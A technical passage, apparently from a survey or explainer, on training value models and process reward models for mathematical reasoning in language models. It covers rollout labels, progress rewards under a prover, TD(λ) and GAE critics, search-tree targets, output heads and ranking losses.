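A perfect predictor of success would also do poorly on ProcessBench, so these results don't show that the models trained on rollouts are bad at predicting success. The usual way to locate an error is to take the first step whose score is below a threshold. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, a correct first step might have a value of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would mark it as an error. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the rollout-trained model recognised only 54.4% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, while the model trained on the larger model's judgments recognised 95.4%.

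One remedy is to measure how much the score changes from one step to the next, one of the methods that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses on ProcessBench. In the counting problem, the fall from 0.62 to 0.2 would identify a2 as a mistake. But the listing step, which contains no error, would lower the score even more, from 0.62 to 0.1.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels with human ones. It used seven models to write the rollouts and counted a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeded. The labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps, and labels from larger models did not reliably match more often.

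Their remedy has two parts. First, a language model checks whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If one does, the rollout counts as a failure. This raised average F1 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates errors, from 30.4 to 44.3. Second, they repeatedly retrained the reward model, replacing labels that differed strongly from its own predictions, which raised F1 to 57.4. The reward model also got better at choosing answers, with best-of-8 accuracy rising from 71.5% to 74.7% after the first change and to 75.9% after the second.

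The correction changes what the score means. Every successful rollout through a2 contains an explicit repair, so a2's label would fall from 0.2 to 0. A label of 0 is right for step correctness, but it underestimates the policy's chance of reaching 67.

An example from Xie and colleagues shows that inaccurate prediction also contributes to the problem. In a solution that requires the prime factors of 10,101, one step treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The model trained on uncorrected rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, which might be a fair prediction if the policy usually went back and factored 481. But the same model gave the finished solution 58.9, which no definition of expected success would justify, because the answer was wrong and could no longer change.

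Outcome labels can still teach some models to check individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier that writes out its reasoning before it judges a solution. The verifier earns a reward only for judging the outcome correctly, but it also gets better at checking steps, because finding a wrong step helps it predict a wrong answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also uses outcome labels, but trains its model to detect the first error instead of predicting success. Such methods still have difficulty with solutions that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, because an answer check labels those solutions as correct.

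Step labels still have an advantage. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its method outperformed an ordinary process reward model trained under the same conditions, but a model with additional large-scale step labels had the best overall score on ProcessBench. General reasoning models can do better still. In Zhang and colleagues' tests in January 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when asked to criticise each solution, while their best process reward model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3.

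### A value belongs to a policy

The Q-value of a2 depends on which policy finishes the solution, but its correctness doesn't. The table compares three policies that all choose a1 60% of the time and succeed after it 90% of the time. They differ only in how often they repair a2.

| Share of a2 rollouts repaired | Q(s, a1) | Q(s, a2) | V(s) | A(s, a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
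| 20% (original policy) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.42 |
| 80% (stronger policy) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 | −0.06 |

For the stronger policy, the gap between the two steps shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1. If a search program used the stronger policy with a value model trained on the original policy's rollouts, the model would still score a2 at about 0.2. The program might then drop a2 in favor of a prefix from which both policies succeed half the time, although the stronger policy would do better from a2.

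The same problem arises during reinforcement learning, because every update changes the policy. A value model has to keep learning as the policy changes, or take information about the policy as an input.

Xie and colleagues regard the dependence of rollout results on the policy as noise, since a step's correctness should be the same for every policy. This is a fair criticism of using rollouts to label correctness. Predictions of success, however, need to depend on the policy, because different policies have different chances of succeeding from the same prefix.

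### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues make deliberate use of this dependence in their process advantage verifiers. These are value models that predict the advantage of a step, or its progress, under a second policy called the prover. The prover, μ, takes over from prefixes that the main policy, π, has written. A step's score is

Qπ(s, a) + αAμ(s, a)

The first term is the main policy's chance of success after the step. The second is the change in the prover's chance of success, weighted by α.

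Setlur and colleagues don't use the prover's Q-value for the second term, because it can reward useless steps. Suppose the main policy restates the question, and a strong prover can solve the problem 95% of the time both before and after this step. The step achieves nothing, so its advantage is 0, but its Q-value under the prover is still 0.95. When they trained models on Q-values from strong provers, the models learned to rephrase the question repeatedly and never solved it.

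*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) supports this choice by proving that any policy's advantages can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is optimal. Using Q-values instead sometimes makes a worse policy optimal. A prover's advantages telescope, as potential-based rewards do, but Q-values don't, so a model rewarded with Q-values can collect more reward by adding steps. The proof doesn't cover Setlur and colleagues' training method, which credits each step only with its own advantage.

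The main policy's own advantages are redundant in training, and they also carry little information on hard problems. If the policy almost never solves a problem, its chance of success is near zero before and after every step, so the advantages are near zero too.

A very weak prover has the same problem, and a very strong one has the opposite problem because it succeeds from both good and bad steps. Setlur and colleagues adjust the prover's strength with best-of-K policies, which sample K completions and keep the best. If the main policy succeeds with probability p and the selection is perfect, the best-of-K policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table shows the resulting gap in success probability between two steps, first in the counting problem and then in a much harder one.

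| K | Gap between steps with Q-values of 0.9 and 0.2 | Gap between steps with Q-values of 0.02 and 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.058 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

A prover with 32 attempts separates the steps about 20 times as clearly as the main policy does on the hard problem, but barely separates them on the counting problem. The right prover strength therefore depends on how often the main policy succeeds.

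The prover's advantages have to separate the steps and also be higher for steps that help the main policy. A prover that is excellent at making lists but poor at correcting for double counting would give the listing step a higher advantage than a1, although the main policy succeeds only 10% of the time after the listing step. In Setlur and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed improvement from one update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the main policy's steps, and shrinks if the two policies' advantages tend to have opposite signs. The theorem assumes that both policies' values are known exactly, which is never true in practice.

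These conditions do not require the prover to be better than the main policy. A weaker model can be useful if it succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones.

### Results with process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was 8% to 10% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain in computational efficiency, 1.5 to 5 times in one place and 5 to 10 times in another.

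That comparison changes both the score and the search method. Beam search with Q-values alone is a better test of the progress term, and it needed 8 times as much computation to match beam search with the combined score. The prover's strength also mattered. For the 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the three Gemma models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

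In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter models. Training with progress rewards also reached the accuracy of training with outcome rewards alone in about a sixth of the iterations. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies, although each soon became stronger than its prover.

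Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration. Outcome rewards discourage every step of a failed solution equally, while progress rewards can encourage a good step even if the solution later goes wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the trained models were more likely to produce at least one correct solution when given many attempts. They also solved problems that the original model had not solved in 256 attempts.

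### Later tests of progress rewards

Rewarding progress also seems to help locate errors. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, labelled the same 80,000 solutions in two ways. One set of labels gave the success rate of eight rollouts, and the second added progress under a smaller prover. With the second set, average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 27.7 to 36.6, and best-of-8 accuracy on MATH rose from 45.4% to 47.2%. The second set took 2.4 times as many tokens to produce.

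The improvement may partly reflect where the scores fall relative to the threshold. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, Lee and colleagues also measured how often a correct step scores higher than an incorrect one. The two models were practically equal on this measure, at 0.759 without progress labels and 0.757 with them.

A suitable prover can be hard to find. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried progress rewards on a task in which a model has to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained never solved it. They made provers from two models that solved it 65% and 85% of the time. These provers gave nonzero advantages for about half of the steps or more, but the trained model still never found a path, and its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

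Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training. The provers may also have been too strong. Each used the best of four attempts, which would raise a success rate of 65% to about 98% if the attempts were independent. The researchers had to write their own version of the method because no official code was available, so their implementation may also differ from the original. Ordinary outcome rewards were enough to solve the problem once they added easier graphs to the training data.

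Progress can also be measured over longer stretches of text. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced the MRT method, compares the chance of success before and after a whole attempt at the problem. Scoring the whole attempt avoids penalising individual steps within it if the attempt turns out to be useful. The prover can be the same model, made to stop thinking and give its best answer.

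Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much computation such rewards take most thoroughly, in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They divided each solution into six segments and rewarded each segment for the change in the policy's own success rate, estimated from four rollouts at each boundary. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but the rollouts used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same total number of tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

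Singh and colleagues used no separate prover, so their result doesn't contradict the argument for one, but it does affect how to read the sixfold saving that Setlur and colleagues reported. That figure counts training iterations but not the rollouts needed to train the verifier. Using one rollout per boundary instead of four reduced the deficit at equal tokens to 6.8 points, but plain GRPO was still ahead in every run.

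## Training a value model from final outcomes

Measuring success rates directly with rollouts used most of the tokens in Singh and colleagues' experiments. A trained value model avoids most of that computation by predicting the success rate from the text in a single pass. Training one requires a target for each prefix, and the only evidence for that target is whether solutions that begin with the prefix end in the correct answer. Targets differ in how many solutions they need, how noisy they are and whose success they measure.

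### Several rollouts from each prefix

The most direct method is to sample N rollouts from a prefix and count the correct ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define two labels from the count:

soft label = (number of correct rollouts) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout is correct, otherwise 0

If 2 of 8 rollouts after a2 (adding 50 and 33 to get 83) reach the correct answer of 67, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

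The soft label is right on average but noisy. If the true chance of success is p, a label from N rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.18 for p = 0.5 and N = 8. With eight rollouts, about 29% of prefixes with an even chance of success would get a label of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

With discounting, each rollout counts as γ^(T−t)R instead of R, so the program also has to record how many steps each one took. Besta and colleagues label prefixes this way and remark that the average usually underestimates the state value because of false negatives. The average is an unbiased estimate of the value of the policy that wrote the rollouts, so the remark can't be true of that value. It would be true if a weaker model wrote the rollouts, or if the answer checker rejected some correct answers.

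The hard label is biased. It equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and more rollouts make the bias worse.

| True chance of success | Marked good, N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 100% |

These percentages are the success rates of a best-of-N policy with perfect selection, like the provers that Setlur and colleagues used. A model trained on hard labels therefore learns the value of a policy that gets N attempts. It still ranks prefixes in the right order, but with N = 8 it gives nearly the same score to a prefix with a 50% chance of success per attempt as to one with a 90% chance.

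Wang, Li and colleagues compared their labels with 160 steps they had judged by hand. With LLaMA2-70B writing four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels were correct. As they added more rollouts, the hard labels became less accurate, which they attribute to false positives, while the soft labels moved closer to the human judgments. They still trained their model on hard labels, because it could then learn to output one of two special tokens, for "has potential" and "no potential", without a change to its architecture. They found no substantial difference in performance between verifiers trained on the two kinds of label. Their verifiers only had to rank finished solutions, so this doesn't show that hard labels give accurate probabilities.

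Wang, Li and colleagues used one model to write the solutions and another, which they call the completer, to write the rollouts. The labels therefore estimate the completer's chance of success. When they removed the test questions from a completer's training data, its labels agreed much less with the human ones, and they concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. This advice is risky for training a value model, because a completer that has memorised the answer 67 can state it after a2 without noticing the double counting. The label would then be too high for a policy facing a new problem.

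The main drawback is the amount of computation. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step. If the solutions averaged five steps, this would require about 18 million completions.

### One outcome for every prefix

A method that needs less compute is to sample one complete solution, check its answer and label every prefix with the result. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier this way in 2021, and *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) does the same for every token of a rollout. In the counting problem, if a solution goes through a2 and a later step corrects the error, every prefix is labeled 1, including the one that ends in the false total of 83.

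A single label like this says little about its prefix, but the labels are right on average. Suppose the policy succeeds from a prefix with probability p, and the network outputs v. The average squared error is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is noise that no network can remove. The rest is smallest at v = p, so the best output after a2 is 0.2, although every label is 0 or 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is also smallest at v = p, where the slope of its average, −p ln v − (1 − p) ln(1 − v), is zero.

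The same long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the network has to learn p from many similar prefixes. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves that cross-entropy recovers the state value if the network can represent the true value function, an assumption called realizability. The paper trains a small network on the language model's hidden states. This adds almost no computation, but a small network is less likely to satisfy the assumption.

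With γ = 1, all prefixes of a solution have the same target, so the network can train on every position in parallel. Discounting makes the targets differ, but they are still easy to calculate once the solution is finished. At γ = 0.9, a prefix ten steps before the last step of a correct solution has a target of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 80 completions. Running eight rollouts from each of ten prefixes would give ten labels, with standard errors of up to 0.18. Generating 80 separate solutions and copying each one's final outcome to ten of its prefixes would give 800 labels, possibly from 80 different problems, with standard errors of up to 0.5. These 800 labels contain only 80 independent results, because all ten prefixes of a solution share one outcome. Copying outcomes is a good choice if the network generalises well between prefixes, but repeated rollouts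 give more reliable information about the differences between steps of the same solution.

Wang, Li and colleagues found that with 10,000 training examples, a verifier trained on rollout labels was about 4 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on the outcomes of whole solutions. That comparison doesn't count the computation used for the rollouts. If both verifiers had been allotted the same number of completions, the outcome-trained one would have had far more solutions to learn from.

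### Mixing in later predictions

A final outcome depends on everything that happens after a prefix, including mistakes many steps later, so it is a noisy target for the prefix's value. Bootstrapping reduces this noise by using the value model's own prediction at a later prefix as the target. In the simplest version, if the policy takes a step from s to s′, the target for V(s) is γV(s′).

Suppose the value model is already accurate after a1 (subtracting the 16 multiples of 6) and after a2. Its target at s is then 0.9 in 60% of solutions and 0.2 in the other 40%. The average is 0.62, which is the correct value at s, and the standard deviation is 0.34, compared with 0.49 for final outcomes. But if the model wrongly predicted 0.6 after a2, the target at s would average 0.78. More solutions wouldn't correct this error until the prediction after a2 improved.

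TD(λ), a method of temporal-difference learning, combines predictions from all later prefixes with the final outcome. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the target for prefix sₜ is

(1 − λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λ^(T−t−1)V(s_T)] + λ^(T−t)R

The parameter λ is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. At λ = 0, the target is the next prediction alone. At λ = 1, it is the final outcome, as in the previous method.

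Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, apply the same idea to advantages. They start with the surprise at each step, known as the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the later errors with decreasing weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … + (γλ)^(T−t)δ_T

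The value after the last step counts as zero. Adding V(sₜ) to Âₜ gives the TD(λ) target for the value model. In the successful solution through a1, the predicted values are 0.62, 0.90 and 0.97, followed by the reward of 1, so the errors are 0.28, 0.07 and 0.03. With γ = 1, the estimated advantage of a1 is 0.28 at λ = 0, 0.37 at λ = 0.95 and 0.38 at λ = 1.

Schulman and colleagues derive λ as a second discount factor by adding a potential-based reward with Φ = V and then discounting the result by γλ instead of γ. But λ and γ cause different errors. If the goal is the undiscounted reward, a γ below 1 biases the policy's updates even when the value model is perfect, while a λ below 1 biases them only when the value model is wrong. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ in their experiments with simulated walking robots.

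### How a final reward fades

λ is commonly set to 0.95, a value taken from tasks such as robot control and video games, where rewards arrive throughout. In a long chain of reasoning, the only reward comes at the end. Its weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000 tokens before.

The weight that the reward loses goes to the model's own predictions, nearly all of it to those within the next hundred tokens, so the target is not pushed towards zero as it is with discounting. Suppose an untrained value model outputs 0.5 for every prefix. In a correct solution, every temporal-difference error is zero except the last, which is 0.5. A thousand tokens before the end, the target is still 0.5 to more than twenty decimal places, so the model learns almost nothing from the outcome there. It has to learn the values near the end first, then use them to learn the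 earlier ones.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO limits how far each update can move the policy and usually gets its advantages from a critic. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With standard PPO, its responses became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of AIME problems.

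Yuan and colleagues blame both the fading reward and the common practice of initialising the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished responses, and it tends to give earlier tokens lower scores because the text looks incomplete. Used as a critic, it predicts values that rise along the response even when the reasoning isn't improving. Early tokens then receive advantages that are too high, which they argue leads the policy to write shorter responses.

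VC-PPO trains the critic on final outcomes from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning begins. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The next table gives the results with a context of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
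| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO, without a critic | – | – | 35.8% |

The policy did better with some bootstrapping than with none. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noisy targets harm a critic less than noisy advantages harm a policy, because the critic averages its targets by regression. Their claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's updates holds for the term −V(sₜ), but when λ is below 1, the advantage also includes later predictions. Schulman and colleagues show that errors in those predictions bias the updates.

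An ablation without separate λ settings for the critic and policy also scored 29.4%. Its other AIME score and its score on a set of science questions match those of the run with λ = 1 for both, so it was probably the same configuration. If so, the ablation shows the benefit of a lower λ for the policy but doesn't test whether the critic needs λ = 1.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, give better evidence on that point. Their method keeps both changes from VC-PPO and adds five more. It scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. The score fell to 33 without separate values of λ, a drop they attribute to the fading reward, and to 11 without the critic's initial training.

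One of the additions makes the policy's λ depend on the length of the response, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The weights in GAE then add up to roughly αl, so the estimate's lookahead is a fixed share of the response length. With α = 0.05, the setting in *VAPO*, λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Replacing this formula with a fixed λ lowered the score from 60 to 45.

Even with this formula, the final reward's weight at the first token of a long response is only about e^(−1/α), which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for α = 0.05, whatever the length. The policy's early steps still depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions, so it matters a lot that the critic learns from undiluted outcomes.

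### Values from a search tree

Besta and colleagues' system x1 gets its targets from Monte Carlo tree search. In its first training phase, the policy learns to mark the end of each step, and a Q-value model learns from the discounted results of rollouts. In the second phase, x1 repeatedly builds a search tree for each training problem, then uses the tree to train both models.

Each node stores the number of times the search has visited it, N, and a running estimate, q, of the Q-value of the step that led to it. The search starts at the root and moves down by choosing the child with the highest value of

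q(child) + [√(N(s) − 1) / (1 + N(child))] × [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂)/c₂)]

The first term favors steps that look good, and the second favors steps the search has rarely tried. The constants c₁ and c₂ control the balance. AlphaZero also multiplies the second term by the policy's probability for the move. x1 leaves this out, and its policy affects the search through the steps it samples.

Rewards in x1 are −1 and +1, so without discounting the Q-values of a1 and a2 are 0.8 and −0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose the search has visited s ten times, a1 six times and a2 three times. With c₁ = 1 and a c₂ large enough to make the logarithm negligible, a1 scores 0.8 + 3/7 = 1.23 and a2 scores −0.6 + 3/4 = 0.15, so the search follows a1.

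When the search reaches a leaf, the policy samples several new steps and the Q-value model scores each one. (The paper's pseudocode passes the old prefix to the model instead of the new one. This must be a misprint, because it would give all the new steps the same score.) If a new step finishes the solution, the program checks the answer and replaces the prediction with the true reward. For example, if the model predicted 0.7 for a wrong final answer, the program replaces 0.7 with −1.

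The search then updates each node on the path back towards the root:

q(s) ← (1 − α)q(s) + αγ × (average of the children's q, weighted by visits)

Here α sets how quickly new estimates replace old ones. In the example, the weighted average is (6 × 0.8 + 3 × (−0.6))/9 = 0.33. If q(s) was 0.1, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.95, the new q(s) is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.33 = 0.21. Repeated updates carry true rewards up the tree and gradually remove the network's original estimate.

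Before training, x1 removes every path that never reached a final answer. It stores the remaining nodes in a buffer and trains the Q-value model to minimise the squared difference between the model's predictions and the tree's estimates. The policy learns from the same trees, through reinforcement learning or by imitating the solutions with the highest values. In use, the system returns the finished solution that the Q-value model scores highest.

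### Whose value a search tree estimates

A soft label averages over steps in proportion to how often the policy takes them, while a search tree averages in proportion to visits, which the selection rule increasingly concentrates on the steps with the highest scores. In the example, if the estimates stay at 0.8 and −0.6, the search won't return to a2 until a1 has had 37 visits.

| Weights on a1 and a2 | Average of the Q-values | Equivalent chance of success |
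|---|---|---|
| policy's probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 1 visit each | 0.10 | 55% |
| 6 and 3 visits | 0.33 | 67% |
| 37 and 3 visits | 0.70 | 85% |

The average is therefore the value of a policy that chooses among steps in proportion to their visits, at this and every lower level of the tree. At the leaves, the estimates come from the Q-value model, which at first predicts the success of the ordinary policy. The average thus reflects a mixture of the two policies that depends on how long the search ran.

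This is a suitable target if the finished system also searches, because the system will then avoid a2 most of the time. For a model that answers without search, 85% is too high. The difference shrinks if the policy learns to choose the same steps as the search. In the limit, both would choose steps in the same proportions, and the tree would estimate the policy's own value.

Search can also inflate the estimates by amplifying errors in the Q-value model. If the model overrates a bad step, the search visits that step more often and gives the error more weight. True rewards correct this only in branches where the search has reached final answers.

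### Output layers and losses

A value model is usually a language model with an output head that produces one number. In x1, Besta and colleagues use a head with three linear layers followed by a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They then rescale the result to the range from −1 to 1. Some critic models write an analysis before giving a score, and some value models learn to rank candidates instead of fitting a target.

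They report that 2σ(z) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, was more stable than tanh, which has the same range of −1 to 1. The two functions differ only in the scale of the input, since 2σ(z) − 1 = tanh(z/2), so the shape of tanh can't be the cause of the instability. A more likely cause is that tanh is twice as steep at zero. A smaller initialisation or learning rate might have fixed the instability.

For a reward of 0 or 1 and γ = 1, Besta and colleagues recommend a sigmoid with cross-entropy. The target is a yes-or-no outcome, and the output is the probability of success. Squared error has the same minimum but corrects confident mistakes more slowly. Suppose the model outputs 0.99 for a wrong solution. The slope of the loss with respect to the sigmoid's input is 0.99 with cross-entropy but only 0.02 with squared error, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.

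For discounted targets, the loss is squared error. Cross-entropy would also work, because it accepts fractional targets and is still minimized by predicting their average. Targets between −1 and 1 would first need rescaling to between 0 and 1. But the output would no longer be a probability of success, and a head that accepts only yes-or-no labels couldn't be trained on a target such as 0.81.

A third option is to divide the range of possible values into bins and train the network to predict which bin the outcome will fall into. The value is then the average of the bin midpoints, weighted by the predicted probabilities. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trains its value model with a similar classification method, using the final outcome as the class label for every token.

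Bins are most useful with discounting. At γ = 0.9, a1 leads to a discounted reward of 0.81 in 90% of rollouts and 0 in the other 10%. A single output would give only the average, 0.729, which mixes the chance of success with the length. With bins, the network can predict both the chance of success and the probable length, if the bins near zero are narrow enough to separate a very late success from a failure.

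| Output and loss | Reward of 0 or 1, γ = 1 | Discounted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, cross-entropy | well suited, output is the chance of success | works with fractional targets in the range 0 to 1 |
| Scaled sigmoid, squared error | works, but slow to correct confident mistakes | well suited |
| Classification over bins | only the bins for 0 and 1 matter | well suited, keeps length and success apart |

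The new head can also disrupt the start of training. In *S3AC*, a method for training critics (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a head with only 2,048 weights produced over 99% of the squared size of the gradient during the first ten updates of a model with 35 billion parameters. Training programs often shrink the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit, so a very large gradient in the head can leave the rest of the network with almost no update. Shen and colleagues gave the head much smaller initial weights, which lowered the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. They also raised the limit from 1 to 10, which reduced the share of updates with a shrunken gradient from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss stayed at 0.20.

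### When the policy changes

Each target depends on the policy that produced it, so training the policy makes the targets outdated. An old value model would still penalise a2 as a serious mistake after the policy had learned to repair it.

The four kinds of target differ in how hard they are to keep current as the policy changes. Labels from repeated rollouts require sampling all the rollouts again. Copied outcomes are already available during reinforcement learning, because each new batch of solutions comes with its results. Bootstrapped targets depend on both the policy and the value model's earlier predictions. x1 keeps adding nodes from new trees to its buffer, and the published algorithm has no step that removes old ones, so some targets may come from a much earlier policy.

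*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) avoids retraining by keeping its value model fixed while the policy learns, but the model's predictions become less reliable as the policy moves away from the one that produced the training data. Similarly, Wang, Li and colleagues found that their reward model lost its advantage over majority voting after reinforcement learning improved the policy. Choosing among 256 solutions to each MATH problem, the reward model was 37.3% accurate before reinforcement learning, against 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards, it was 41.1% accurate, against 42.3%. They conclude that the original reward model was too weak for the stronger policy, though the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was weakness or outdated labels.

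The policy also starts to write different prefixes during training. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses would have few long, correct solutions in its training data and could learn to associate length itself with failure.

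They therefore first trained the critic on solutions from policies of different strengths. At the start of reinforcement learning, it predicted outcomes better than a critic trained on solutions from the initial policy alone, and the policy improved faster, although the two critics also had different amounts of training data. A critic trained on several policies begins by predicting a blend of their values and then has to adapt to the current policy, so Shen and colleagues gave it a learning rate five times as high as the policy's and trained it twice on each batch.

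The critic is trained with λ = 1 and γ = 1, so its target at every token is the final outcome. The policy's advantages use the length-dependent λ from *VAPO*, but with α set to 1.5. The final reward then keeps about half of its weight at the first token of a long response, which reduces the effect of errors in the critic.

With a 397-billion-parameter model, this achieved an average score of 87.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the average on seven benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 80.5, but about 1.5 points of that gain came from also using the critic to select medium-difficulty training problems.

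Many developers still train without a critic. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a critic roughly doubles the computation for training updates and takes up a lot of memory, because it is often another large language model. Shen and colleagues measured a smaller overall increase of 27% to 40% in the time per policy update, since generating the solutions takes much of that time with or without a critic.

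## Learning Q-values from rankings, later predictions and probability ratios

The training targets so far estimate how often a policy succeeds from a prefix. A model can also learn a Q-function from how the steps of a solution should rank, from the best score among possible next steps, or from the probabilities that a trained language model gives to the text. None of these methods produces a plain probability of success, so their scores need more care to interpret.

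### Ranking the steps of a solution

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, presented the Process Q-value Model (PQM) in October 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025. PQM learns to put steps in the right order instead of matching a separate label for each one. Its Q-value is the log-odds of success:

Q = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that the policy reaches the correct answer after the step. In the counting problem, p is 0.9 after a1 (subtracting the 16 multiples of 6) and 0.2 after a2 (adding 50 and 33 to get 83), so the log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. When p is 0.5, the log-odds are 0. The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability.

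The theory concerns an "ideal optimal policy" with two assumed properties. After a correct prefix, its next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong, and it reaches the right answer more often from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. Li and Li's theorem then ranks all the steps of a solution:

last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ bare problem < first correct step < … < last correct step

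The proof averages over the possible next steps. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time after a correct next step and 20% of the time after a wrong one, and its next step is correct 95% of the time. Before that step, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. A correct step raises this chance slightly, to 0.9, because it removes the risk of a mistake at that step, while a wrong step lowers it to 0.2. This is why the theorem has a large gap between wrong and correct steps but only small rises between correct ones.

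PQM learns the ranking with this loss:

loss = −(1/|C|) Σₜ ln [ exp(Q(cₜ)) / ( Σ_{q≤t} exp(Q(c_q)) + Σ_w exp(Q(w) + ζ) ) ]

The correct steps are c₁, c₂ and so on, and there are |C| of them. c₀ is the bare problem, whose score the loss sets to 0. The last sum covers the wrong steps, w. The loss is low when each correct step scores well above the bare problem, the earlier correct steps and all the wrong steps.

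The margin ζ makes wrong steps count for more. Without a margin, a wrong step that already scores −5 contributes only exp(−5) ≈ 0.007 to the denominator, compared with 1 for the bare problem, so it has almost no effect on training. With ζ = 4, it contributes exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, and training continues to push its score down.

### A worked equation

Li and Li compare PQM with a classifier trained with cross-entropy on the same data to predict whether each step is correct. Their example is a failed attempt to solve x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, whose only solution is 5.

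| Step | Classifier | PQM score | Sigmoid of PQM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x − 4 = √(11 − 2x) | 0.916 | −0.31 | 0.424 |
| 2. Square both sides | 0.882 | −0.05 | 0.487 |
| 3. x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x | 0.848 | −0.07 | 0.482 |
| 4. x² − 8x + 5 = 2x (wrong) | 0.628 | −5.45 | 0.004 |
| 5. x² − 10x + 5 = 0 | 0.584 | −5.49 | 0.004 |
| 6. (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0 | 0.489 | −6.16 | 0.002 |
| 7. The answer is 5 and 1 | 0.399 | −6.81 | 0.001 |

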